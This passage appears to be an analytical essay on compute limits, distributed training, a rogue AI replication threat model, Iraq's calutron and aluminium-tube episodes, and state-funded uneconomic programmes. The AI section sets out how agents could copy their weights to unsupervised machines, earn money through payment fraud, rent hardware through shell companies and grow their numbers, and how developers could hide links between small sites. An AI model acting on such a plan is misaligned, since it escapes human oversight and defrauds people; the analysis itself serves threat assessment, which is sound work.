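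The figures also prompted a debate about whether governments could enforce limits on AI development by monitoring large clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called them "really bad news" for most such proposals, because developers might soon build dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. He noted that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so its largest ones may have used more. Both points seem right, because a limit designed for the largest models will miss efficient smaller ones but may still catch the first model to reach a new capability.

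### Training across many small sites

A developer might also escape limits on large clusters by spreading one training run over many small ones. This is difficult because in ordinary training, all the chips exchange their results after every step, thousands of times a day, which requires very fast connections. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Douillard and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method, found that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though their models were tiny by current standards.

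Prime Intellect, an American start-up, measured the overhead in a larger test. Its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 14 machines across three continents. Hardware utilisation was 43.3 per cent with no communication between sites, 41.4 per cent with sites across the United States and 36.0 per cent with sites around the world. The same work therefore took about 5 per cent more hardware time within one country and 20 per cent more worldwide, which would deter almost no one.

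But the run took only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, and each machine could hold the whole model. A much larger model would have to be split among many machines at each site, and each exchange would involve far more data. The true penalty is also higher if infrequent averaging makes the model learn less from each step, because utilisation measures only how busy the chips are.

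Under the new export rule's limit on cluster size, a site just below the threshold, with 760 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Forty such sites would need 96 days with no loss of efficiency, or about 116 days if a modest penalty made the work take 1.2 times as long. A developer could therefore avoid nearly all of the delay the limit imposes on a single site by splitting the work, even with about three weeks of overhead.

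The rule seems to cover this case. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres include facilities that share resources and balance workloads over digital connections, and that their combined computing power counts towards the threshold. Forty sites training one model would probably count as linked. A developer evading the rule would have to hide the link between them, for example by renting each site through a different company. The main burdens would be secrecy and the risk of getting caught, which the measured overhead leaves out.

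### AI systems that copy themselves

In the second sense of replication, an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, might copy itself without any rival developer. It could copy its weights to machines that nobody supervises, earn money and rent more machines for further copies. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes describe this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They looked for an obstacle that would keep the number of copies small and found no decisive one.

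METR's argument is largely economic. METR suggests the agents could start with business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and request a payment. It estimates that a 5 per cent share of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate depends on a market well above the losses victims report to the FBI, which were about $2.9 billion in 2023; 5 per cent of that would be $145 million. The agents could spend the money on chips, using shell companies to hide who was buying. METR also pointed out that many models could run on ordinary gaming cards, which sellers could hardly restrict with identity checks.

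The hardware needs of the strongest models have grown since then. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.4, takes up about 375 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Running it would take 16 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, or two of Nvidia's B300 chips. The Business Times gives the rental price of a B300 in late November 2026 as $7.19 an hour, so two cost about $345 a day, or $126,000 a year. With an income of $145 million and no other expenses, the agents could rent about 1,150 such pairs. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the planned size of GLM-5.5, would need six B300s and cost three times as much to run.

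Each pair of chips could run several copies of the agent at once. If r is what one copy earns in a day, c is what its computing would cost on good hardware and k is the efficiency penalty of the hardware it really has, the population can pay its way only if

r > k × c

Suppose a pair of B300s runs 20 copies, so that c, the daily cost of running each copy, is about $17. Suppose each copy earns $50 a day, and setting up a new one costs $1,000 for things like deposits and false identities. Each copy then makes $33 a day and can pay for another in about 30 days. On hardware half as efficient, the profit falls to $15 or $16 a day and the wait rises to about 65 days. On hardware a third as efficient, each copy loses almost $2 a day and the population shrinks.

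A threefold cost penalty would therefore end this population, while China's government has paid more than that for years. Governments can cover a programme's losses with tax revenue. An AI system without a sponsor has no such income, so cost could contain it more reliably than it contains a state. This no longer holds if a government or a wealthy sympathiser funds the system.

The margin depends heavily on r, and competition would probably reduce it. People can use the same models for the same work, legal or criminal, without hiding the machines they run on. If the computing for a task costs them $17, they can charge slightly more and still profit, but an agent that spends $35 on computing would lose money at that price. Fraud is less exposed to price competition, but as more agents target the same companies, those companies will become more careful and each agent will earn less.

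Cost offers less protection when the computing power is stolen. An agent that breaks into other people's machines does not pay for their electricity or rental, so it can use very inefficient hardware and still make a profit. Its main obstacles are the effort of breaking in and the risk of discovery. A large model spread over many hijacked gaming cards would also run slowly, because the cards would have to exchange data over home Internet connections. The agent could use a smaller model that fits on one card, but it would be less skilled and would probably earn less.

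The best public measurements of these abilities come from AISI, which tested models on 11 simplified tasks from its RepliBench collection, including passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, which the economic argument depends on, and worse at copying themselves to the new machines and staying there. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory at that time, and had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

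An agent has to complete the whole sequence. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, it would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. That rate would be low for a single attempt but high for an agent that could try again cheaply.

Those results are now more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. If that pace continued, that length had roughly quadrupled by the end of 2026. The break-in at OpenAI in September 2026, in which three people used Claude, also suggests that agents can now help with some of the hardest technical steps, although people directed the work. An agent built on an open model can download the model's weights, so it doesn't need to steal them.

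## Why did analysts miss Iraq's calutrons, and why were they wrong again in 2002?

Western analysts first underestimated Iraq's tolerance for waste, then overestimated it. Before the 1991 Gulf War they overlooked an enormous uranium enrichment project, largely because they thought nobody would use such an inefficient method. In 2002 the CIA cited that project as a reason to believe Iraq would again settle for a poor design, but Iraq was building nothing of the kind.

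### How a calutron works

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bomb-makers need. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 90 per cent for a weapon. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field in a vacuum, which bends their path. The lighter atoms turn more tightly, so the two kinds land in different places, where separate pockets catch them. The physicists Gsponer and Hurni (1995), in *Iraq's calutrons*, give the distance between the two beams after half a turn as

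d = R × m / M

where R is the radius of the curve, m the difference in mass and M the average mass. With a radius of one metre, the beams land 100 × 3/238 = 1.26 centimetres apart.

Calutrons separate isotopes well but very slowly. A beam of 100 milliamps, which is strong for such a machine, carries about 21 grams of uranium a day, of which only 0.15 grams is uranium-235. Collecting 15 kilograms of uranium-235 in a year, roughly enough for one bomb, would take nearly 270 such beams running continuously without losses. One pass through a high-output machine enriches uranium to no more than 10 to 20 per cent, so a second set of machines has to process it again. The work is also laborious because calutrons handle uranium in batches, and workers have to extract the product from the pockets and clean the tank to recover the uranium that missed them.

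The United States used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, but by mid-1945 it had a cheaper method, gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. It began shutting the calutrons down soon after the war. Later, several countries turned to gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. The gas flows continuously from one machine to the next, so operators don't have to scrape and reload the machines. Gsponer and Hurni write that centrifuges need comparatively little energy and fit into small plants that are easy to hide, but are somewhat harder to build.

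Electricity was a smaller obstacle for Iraq than it sounds. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), the best early account of the programme, was written by Davis and Kay after both had taken part in the UN inspections. It reports that the main calutron plant, at Tarmiya near Baghdad, had a 175-megawatt substation. At full load, the substation would have delivered about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 5 US cents each, that comes to $77 million, less than 4 per cent of the $2 billion to $3 billion that the Tarmiya complex was expected to cost.

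### Why Iraq chose it

Gsponer and Hurni think the cheapest and fastest way for a developing country to build a bomb, if nobody interferes, is to produce plutonium in a small reactor. Iraq had bought a suitable reactor, Osirak, from France, and Israel bombed it in June 1981. According to Davis and Kay, the attack cost Iraq $750 million in hard currency. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran the nuclear programme, told inspectors that the government then switched to uranium enrichment, partly because the factories and trained staff would be useful for other things. In 1982 Iraq began to explore several enrichment methods at once.

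Calutrons became Iraq's main method because it could build them without much help. After the 2003 invasion, the United States and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for banned weapons. *Nuclear*, a volume of the group's 2004 report, attributes the choice of calutrons to the published literature on them and to the skills Iraqi engineers already had. The US government had released the technical details between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s because it believed calutrons were too inefficient for any country to use them to make the large quantities a bomb requires. The release reduced the fixed cost for anyone who wanted to try.

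The parts were also easy to get. Davis and Kay found that export controls covered none of the materials, machine tools, vacuum components or electronics. The largest parts, the magnets, weighed more than 50 tons each with their coils. Iraq ordered the iron cores from Europe as rough castings, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and finished them in its own workshops. Iraq rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. It also had large hydroelectric plants that stood idle much of the time.

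Centrifuges would have been more efficient, but Iraq had no good design for one when it chose calutrons. It started building Tarmiya in late 1987. German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad only in August 1988, and from then on Iraq pursued both methods. An outsider who compared the efficiency of calutrons with that of the world's best centrifuges would have been comparing them with machines Iraq did not yet know how to make.

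The penalty was also lower than it had been in 1945. Iraq's engineers shaped their magnets to focus the beams better, and added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing. During development, they got the machines to run more than half the time. Davis and Kay think the failure to allow for such gains was an important reason experts underestimated the method.

Even so, the sums were huge. Davis and Kay valued the whole weapons programme between 1981 and 1991, including centrifuges and bomb design, at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, and put its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. (The Iraq Survey Group gives a figure of only several thousand, possibly because it left out construction and factory workers.) Iraq had already lost a reactor to bombing, and it was building a copy of Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, in the north, partly as a backup in case the original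 was put out of action.

In RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (1991), a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the energy analyst Amory Lovins criticised American officials for thinking about how they would make a bomb instead of how Iraq could. He wrote that there are about twenty known routes to a bomb and that the officials had assumed Iraq would choose the most sophisticated and efficient one, although a less refined route would also work.

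### Eight separators out of seventy

The calutrons had produced very little when the war stopped them. Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 separators. Iraq began installing them in January 1990, at about one a month, and when the bombing started a year later, eight were running and 17 were in assembly. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 per cent. That uranium contained 24 grams of uranium-235, less than a five-hundredth of what a bomb would need. Iraq had enriched less than a gram to above 10 per cent.

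The Iraq Survey Group gives a much lower figure, saying that Tarmiya was producing "micrograms of enriched uranium" in early 1991. It does not explain the difference, and may have been counting only highly enriched material. On either figure, Iraq had far too little for a weapon.

How soon Iraq would have had enough is much less certain. An article from the Middle East Policy Council, a Washington policy group, gives two further estimates. One is for a crash programme that Iraq began after invading Kuwait in August 1990. That programme would have used highly enriched fuel that France and Russia had supplied for research reactors.

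| Source | Route | Goal | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Kay | Calutrons | Material for one bomb | 18 to 30 months |
| RMI, quoting a press report of August 1991 | Iraq's own enrichment | Material for one bomb | One to two years |
| Middle East Policy Council | Iraq's own plants | A bomb | About two years |
| US intelligence estimate quoted by the Middle East Policy Council | Reactor fuel | A crude device too big for a missile | Six months to a year |

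According to the press report, US intelligence had previously expected Iraq to need five or ten years. The estimates differ partly because they cover different routes and goals. Building a weapon takes more than material, and inspectors found that Iraq had no working bomb design. The Iraq Survey Group also lists obstacles to the crash programme, including unfinished centrifuges and difficulty recovering uranium from the fuel.

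The estimate for calutrons depends mainly on how well the machines would have worked. Davis and Kay calculate that all 70 separators would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year at their design performance. If Iraq had added one separator a month and all had performed as designed, it would have had roughly 12 to 24 kilograms after 30 months, or about one bomb's worth. But one of the separators at Tarmiya reached only two-thirds of the planned beam current and ran 15 to 25 per cent of the time instead of 55 per cent, which gave about a quarter of the planned output. If all the separators had performed like that, they would have produced only 3 to 6 kilograms in 30 months, even if the second stage, which Iraq had not tested, had worked perfectly. Davis and Kay admired the engineering but did not know whether Iraq could have brought the full set up to standard.

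### Why nobody recognised the plant

Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons a "major prewar intelligence error", and blame independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as well as the spy agencies. Even after inspectors had begun to uncover the project, some specialists found it hard to believe. Gsponer and Hurni cite a 1983 review of enrichment and weapons proliferation that had already called the calutron "no longer a viable process" for producing enriched uranium, though they otherwise praise the review.

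According to the Middle East Policy Council's article, the agencies weren't worried because they believed that no nation would choose an obsolete method and assumed that satellites would reveal such a large, energy-intensive plant at an early stage.

Satellites could show the buildings at Tarmiya but not their purpose, and during the Gulf War American analysts identified the site as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Iraq had buried the power lines and left out the fences and air defences that would have marked the site as important, although the surrounding area was closed to outsiders. Iraq also knew something about what satellites could see, because the United States had shared satellite intelligence with it during the Iran–Iraq War. Lovins thought a calutron plant could pass for a civilian metal or chemical works.

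The discovery owed a lot to luck. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it, and the Americans bombed both Tarmiya and its twin heavily. After the ceasefire, a defector who said he was an electrical engineer described a huge calutron project. In June 1991, inspectors came under fire from Iraqi security men while chasing and photographing a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying away parts of the magnets. Iraq admitted to the project soon afterwards.

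### What Gsponer saw at CERN

André Gsponer disputes that the calutrons were a surprise. In 1979 he was a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. A colleague, Klaus Freudenreich, told him that an Iraqi engineer had been asking detailed questions about the construction of a large and unusual magnet. The engineer said he had been sent by Jafar, who had worked with Freudenreich at CERN. He also said he was interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, and this one was not superconducting. Gsponer noticed that the magnet's shape would suit a ring of calutrons and concluded that Iraq was considering them.

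Later evidence supports Gsponer's conclusion. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) quotes a 1999 interview with Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected. He said that Iraq had collected computer programs for designing calutron magnets in the 1970s, some of them from CERN. The same publication cites unpublished American studies from the late 1970s that found that a country with a secret weapons programme could use calutrons to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb material. Some American specialists were therefore taking the method seriously at about the time of the engineer's visit.

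Gsponer's warning did not reach the public. He mentioned Iraq's interest in large magnets in a 1980 draft but cut the passage before publication, partly because he feared for his safety and that of his former colleagues. When he told the story in 1995, his CERN colleagues were hostile. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer, 2001) recounts that the Nobel laureate Jack Steinberger called Gsponer's stories of military use of CERN "pure invention". Steinberger also wrote that Jafar had no military motives while he was there. Neither objection explains why an engineer would give an implausible reason for studying a magnet.

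Gsponer goes further and argues that Western governments must have known about the calutrons. He and Hurni write that a project costing more than $10 billion and employing at least 10,000 people could hardly have stayed hidden. They suggest that governments may have let it grow until they could justify using force, and then staged its discovery.

This is much harder to believe. Western governments knew that Iraq wanted a bomb, and President Bush named its nuclear potential as a target on the first night of the air war. But if his commanders had known what Tarmiya was, they would surely have sent bombers there at once, instead of leaving it to a plane returning from another mission. David Albright, an American expert on Iraq's programme whom Gsponer and Hurni quote, took a more moderate view in 1993. He thought intelligence agencies had missed the full scope of the programme but had known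 enough to justify some kind of intervention, and that governments had not pursued their leads aggressively.

### Sixty thousand aluminium tubes

Ten years after the war, Iraq tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, in breach of UN sanctions. A centrifuge needs a strong, light tube as its rotor, the part that spins. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the CIA stated in a June 2001 paper that the tubes' dimensions matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s. In November 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency accepted that the tubes might be for rockets, but thought their specifications fitted Iraq's earlier rotor designs. It estimated that Iraq could use them to build a working set of centrifuges in five to seven years.

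One objection was that the aluminium tubes would make poor centrifuges. Before 1991 Iraq had been working with carbon fibre and maraging steel, a very strong alloy. The CIA's *Iraq* (2002), an assessment dated 12 March, conceded that aluminium would be "a major step back". It calculated that Iraq would need about 10,000 aluminium centrifuges to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. Davis and Kay had written that a thousand or more European-type centrifuges would make enough for several weapons a year. By these estimates, Iraq would need at least ten times as many machines per bomb if it used aluminium.

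The CIA answered the objection by arguing that Iraq might have lost the people, suppliers and factories it needed for better machines, and that it had been "willing to use inefficient and outdated enrichment technologies before", as with the calutrons. Analysts had learned from 1991 not to rule out a project because its method was poor.

Other parts of the government disagreed with the CIA. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), about ten agencies voted on a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, and the CIA's view won a majority. The Department of Energy, which had developed America's own centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. In a passage reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment, the bureau cited the very large quantity of tubes, the way Iraq had tested them and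 Iraq's unusual carelessness about secrecy. Still, even the Department of Energy accepted that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme.

### The postwar finding

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it. It judged that the tubes were "best explained by" Iraq's production of 81-millimetre rockets, copies of an Italian design. Its investigators found thousands of the tubes and a finished rocket at a rocket factory. They found no programme to develop a centrifuge that could use the tubes. The former head of the centrifuge programme told them that nobody in Iraq could have redesigned the machine around a rotor of that size.

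It was still unclear why Iraq had asked for tubes more precise than its rockets seemed to need. In 1997 its drawings allowed the weight of a tube to vary by 150 grams either way, but a committee set up in 2000 reduced this to 30 grams. When the imports failed to arrive, Iraq made less precise tubes itself, tested them successfully in rockets and approved them in January 2003, while still trying to buy the precise ones abroad.

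The Iraq Survey Group attributed most of this to bad management. The rockets were inaccurate, and the committee tightened the specifications without a proper engineering study, partly to look effective to a feared superior. The engineer in charge of production set one tolerance twice as tight as necessary because he was afraid he would have to pay for tubes that failed inspection. The Defense Intelligence Agency had noted that the tubes' anodised coating would protect them from corrosive uranium gas. The Iraq Survey Group instead traced the coating to an earlier batch of uncoated rocket tubes, which had corroded while stored outdoors.

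Much of this account comes from Iraqi officials, who had reason to deny a nuclear purpose and contradicted one another on several points. But the Iraq Survey Group also had evidence from technical drawings, captured documents and the rocket factory. It acknowledged that some inconsistencies remained but did not find that they pointed to centrifuges.

Analysts who believed the tubes were for centrifuges made two incompatible assumptions about Iraq. They thought its nuclear engineers would accept a centrifuge design at least ten times worse than the best one those engineers had known. Yet they also argued that the tubes were too good for rockets, which assumes that Iraq's rocket engineers would not waste money on needless precision. In fact, the rocket programme did waste money this way.

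### Evidence that could have corrected the errors

Iraq's record with calutrons was relevant in 2002, but analysts should have given it much less weight than they did. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that an order of tubes is for centrifuges or for rockets. Iraq's rocket engineers had used similar tubes before, so the chance that they would order these might be 80 per cent. The chance that its centrifuge engineers would order them might be 5 per cent if Iraq insisted on good centrifuges, or 20 per cent if it tolerated bad ones, as its use of calutrons suggested it might. The probability that the tubes are for centrifuges is then 5/85, or 6 per cent, without the calutron precedent and 20/100, or 20 per cent, with it. The precedent more than triples the probability, but rockets are still four times as likely.

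The facts about the rockets were available before the war. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* reports that the tubes had the same alloy and dimensions as rocket tubes Iraq had bought in the 1980s. Experts at the Department of Energy also noted that a centrifuge programme would have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialised components, and that nobody had seen Iraq trying to buy them. An international group of centrifuge experts advising the IAEA agreed.

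Analysts missed Iraq's calutrons before 1991, but calutrons use ordinary parts that Iraq could buy freely or make at home, so a lack of suspicious purchases was weak evidence that it wasn't building them. Centrifuges need unusual materials and precise components, many of them subject to export controls. Before 1991 Iraq evaded those controls on a large scale, yet Western governments still learned that it had a centrifuge programme. The absence of such purchases in 2002 was therefore much better evidence against a centrifuge programme than it would have been against a calutron programme.

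Analysts in the 1980s could have caught their mistake by listing what a calutron plant needs and checking whether Iraq was acquiring it. They would have listed huge iron magnet cores, a very large power supply, plants for uranium chemistry and physicists who knew about particle beams. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have raised the alarm. No single purchase proved anything, and the foundry that cast the iron may not have known what it was for. But when inspectors examined the ruins of Tarmiya, the amount of power, the layout and the supporting equipment all suggested calutrons. Analysts who had considered the method possible might have asked about the power supply years earlier.

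They would also have had to study how Iraq's situation had changed. In the late 1980s Iraq had money, a large scientific staff and a good chance of keeping its work secret. By 2002 the war and the inspectors had destroyed most of the equipment, and several of the best centrifuge experts had left the country. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam still valued nuclear weapons, but he cared more about ending UN sanctions, and getting caught with a new enrichment programme would have ruined his chances. His willingness to pay for calutrons in 1987 was therefore poor evidence of what he would risk for centrifuges in 2002.

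## When have states paid for uneconomic programmes, and when have they refused?

An uneconomic programme is one that a state pursues even though it could get the same good more cheaply another way, or the good would sell for less than it costs to produce. Iraq's calutrons were one example. Other governments have also paid for such programmes, sometimes at ten times the market price or more, while some have refused programmes that would have cost much less. Governments were more likely to pay if they doubted that the cheaper supply would last, and more likely to refuse if the expensive one would arrive too late to help them. The size of the extra cost explains little about which programmes they chose to fund.

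### Enriching uranium three ways at once

When the US government committed to building an atomic bomb in 1942, nobody knew which method of making the explosive material would work. In May, James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, counted five possible methods and guessed that backing all of them might cost $500 million. He argued that Germany might be ahead, and that dropping any method might mean dropping the fastest.

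The government built three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors elsewhere to make plutonium. According to Brookings' *The costs of the Manhattan Project*, by the end of 1945 the gaseous diffusion plant had cost $512 million, the calutron plant $478 million, and a thermal diffusion plant, which used heat to separate the isotopes, $16 million. If the government had known in advance that gaseous diffusion would work, it could have left out the other two and saved $493 million, or 26 per cent of the project's $1.89 billion total.

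Most of that spending was still useful. Gaseous diffusion ran late, and in 1945 the enrichment plants worked in series, with the calutrons doing the final enrichment. The heavy water plants were closer to pure insurance. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, explains that they were a back-up in case graphite failed in the plutonium reactors. The plants cost $27 million, but graphite worked and the project never used their output on a large scale.

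Delay would have cost far more than duplication. In a comment under Wellerstein's article, Stan Norris cites a Pentagon estimate that the war cost the United States $288 billion, or about $210 million a day. Counting only money, the calutron plant was worth building if it was expected to shorten the war by just over two days.

The US government didn't agree to the Manhattan Project's final bill at the outset. According to the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, the first estimates for building the calutron plant were $12 million to $17 million, soon raised to $35 million (quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded*, 2025). Wellerstein's breakdown puts the construction cost at $301 million, though for a much larger plant. In December 1942 President Roosevelt's advisers told him the whole project would cost about $400 million,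 roughly a fifth of its final cost.

Money alone was also not enough. Copper for the calutrons' magnets was scarce, so the US Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver as a substitute, a loan that a private company could hardly have obtained at any price.

### Germany's petrol from coal

Germany had plenty of coal but very little oil, and fuel shortages had hurt it badly in the First World War. By the mid-1920s its chemists had two ways to turn coal into liquid fuel. Hydrogenation adds hydrogen to coal at high temperature and up to 700 atmospheres of pressure. The Fischer–Tropsch process uses steam to turn coal into a simple gas, then passes the gas over a catalyst to make oil. Neither could compete with imports, which *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) describes as several times less expensive.

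The government closed the gap mainly by raising import duties. According to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163*, the duty on imported oil rose from 77 to 129 marks a tonne in April 1930. Krammer reports that the duty on petrol had reached 271 marks by December 1936. After the war, a director of the chemical company I.G. Farben told British investigators from BIOS that hydrogenation cost 240 to 250 marks a tonne and Fischer–Tropsch cost 320. If hydrogenation cost about the same in 1936, the duty alone was higher than the cost of making petrol that way in Germany.

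Private companies put up much of the capital. According to a Nuremberg trial volume in the Mazal Library, the German government guaranteed I.G. Farben a price and a sales volume in December 1933. The following year it forced the brown-coal companies into a combine that would build more plants at their expense. A 1936 plan called for ten hydrogenation plants costing 1,150 million marks. Krammer's figures put the planned private share at 574 million, of which only 12 million was government credit.

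The Nazi government supported hydrogenation mainly to prepare for war, but I.G. Farben also gained, since it had already spent enormous sums on the process and needed a return. Before the Nazis took power, a Berlin newspaper quoted in the Mazal Library volume complained that consumers were paying for "enormous wrong investments". Carl Krauch, an I.G. Farben director, testified that officials also wanted jobs for the unemployed.

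A report used at Nuremberg said that Germany had sought independence in oil ["without regard to cost"](#).

That verdict, printed in the Mazal Library volume, is too strong. Germany kept buying cheap foreign oil for as long as it could, and in 1938 the government cut its production target by 15 per cent because steel, labour and private capital were short.

Germany's synthetic fuel programme produced fuel on a large scale. Stranges reports in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45* that the country had twelve hydrogenation and nine Fischer–Tropsch plants by 1945. Krammer puts synthetic output at 4.1 million tonnes in 1941, about a third of all the oil produced in Axis Europe. But the plants were large and easy to find. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that their output fell from 316,000 tonnes a month when the Allies began bombing them systematically in the spring of 1944 to 17,000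 tonnes in September.

### South Africa refuses, then pays

South Africa is the most informative of these cases because it turned down the same technology several times before buying it. Sparks (2016) traces the decisions through government and company archives in *Between 'Artificial Economics' and the 'Discipline of the Market'*. In the late 1930s a mining house, Anglovaal, asked the state for nearly £15 million and a protected share of the petrol market. The finance minister replied that the industry would have to stand on its own merits. Even in 1942, during the war, the head of the state's development corporation, who had once worked on the project himself, still thought it was cheaper to store imported oil.

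The government changed its mind in 1950 and set up a state company, Sasol, because it wanted a domestic source of fuel and an economy less dependent on gold. Many Afrikaners also distrusted private and foreign owners. Sasol's first plant had serious technical problems until the end of the decade. A fuel levy and tariff protection kept Sasol going, and its managing director, Etienne Rousseau, wrote privately that making oil from coal required "artificial economics and Government protection".

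In 1960 the state again refused to pay, shelving plans to expand Sasol because oil was plentiful and cheap. It did so even though the risk of sanctions had risen that March, when police killed 69 protesters at Sharpeville. Rousseau advised the government to buy and store oil instead, although a bigger plant would have enlarged his company. The government began to build a second plant only after oil prices jumped in 1973. It ordered a third, a copy of the second, almost as soon as the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut off its main oil supplier.

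The extra cost of making oil from coal was at its lowest when South Africa made its largest commitment to it. In a 2008 article reproduced with the ANC's *Oil Fuels Apartheid* (1985), the journalist Terry Bell estimates that oil from coal cost close to $30 a barrel in the 1960s, when crude cost no more than $10. After 1979 crude cost about $30 as well. The country's oil supply was also least secure when it made the commitment, so the decision does not show whether security or the lower extra cost mattered more.

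The new plants were expensive all the same. The ANC, which was campaigning for a tighter embargo and had reason to stress the cost, said that the government had spent more than $10 billion on three plants that made about 85,000 barrels a day. That is nearly $118,000 for each barrel of daily output. If capital cost 10 per cent a year, it added about $32 to the cost of each barrel, not counting the cost of mining the coal. The state could not pay for the whole expansion itself, so it sold shares in Sasol to help fund it.

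The South African state was paying for protection against a complete cut-off of oil imports, which never came. Importing oil remained possible, and cheaper, under the embargo. The ANC put imports at more than 60 per cent of the country's oil, and in 1980 the government paid oil companies an incentive of $8 a barrel to keep bringing it in. Motorists covered such premiums through fuel levies, according to Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid*.

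South Africa kept subsidising Sasol's synthetic fuel after sanctions ended. Oil & Gas Journal's *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role* reports that the government paid Sasol whenever crude fell below $23 a barrel, a threshold it later cut to $18. The subsidy was worth 984 million rand between April and November 1998, according to the Mail & Guardian.

### South Africa's enrichment plants

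South Africa also developed its own way to enrich uranium, which was to blow uranium gas into fixed tubes at high speed so that the gas spun. A pilot plant made the material for six atomic bombs. A larger one, the Z-plant, made fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town.

South Africa's enrichment process used about four times as much electricity as gaseous diffusion, an older method, and about 200 times as much as commercial centrifuges. Auf der Heyde (1993), in *The South African nuclear fuel industry*, gives 9,200 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment, against 2,500 for gaseous diffusion. World Nuclear News' *New South African enrichment process* puts the figure at about 10,000 and implies that commercial centrifuges need only about 50.

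The financial penalty was smaller. Auf der Heyde calculates that the Z-plant's average production cost between 1988 and 1992 was 3,014 rand per unit, 19 times the market price of 157 rand. But he averages the yearly costs, which gives the first year, when the plant made very little, the same weight as the others. Dividing total spending by total output gives about 1,670 rand, or 11 times the market price. By 1993 the cost had fallen to four times the market price. None of these production costs includes building the plant.

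South Africa built the Z-plant, a uranium enrichment plant, because of sanctions. In the late 1970s the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for the Koeberg nuclear power station, though South Africa later managed to buy some in Europe. Sanctions explain much less about why the Z-plant was still running in 1993, when the world had far more enrichment capacity than it needed. The Atomic Energy Corporation, which ran the plant, argued that closure would harm its other work and break its contracts with the national electricity company, which had been paying about twice the market price under them. Auf der Heyde found these arguments weak and apparently self-serving.

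South Africa's nuclear bombs cost less than its reactor fuel programme. Auf der Heyde puts the pilot plant's total cost at about 770 million rand, or roughly 130 million rand for each of the six bombs. In 1987/88 alone, the state gave the Atomic Energy Corporation 706 million rand.

### North Korea's bomb

A few nuclear warheads may have been North Korea's cheapest way to deter an attack. Its economy is a small fraction of South Korea's, so it could not have matched the South and its American ally in conventional weapons.

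The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that North Korea spent $667 million on nuclear weapons in 2020. That would be about 2 per cent of an economy of some $30 billion, though both numbers are rough because the government publishes no reliable accounts. The weapons cost the country roughly four times as much each year in lost exports, after UN sanctions banned most of its main exports in 2016 and 2017. South Korea's trade agency estimated that exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $0.2 billion in 2018.

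In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused the country in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and by 2017 had tested one with a yield of more than 100 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

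### Germany turns down the bomb and builds the V-2

German scientists began studying nuclear weapons in 1939, before the Americans had a serious programme. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and handed the research to a civilian council. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Werner Heisenberg and other physicists that June. In his memoirs, *Inside the Third Reich*, he recalls that they asked for so little money that he suggested they take more. When they later told him to expect nothing for three or four years, he gave up on a bomb.

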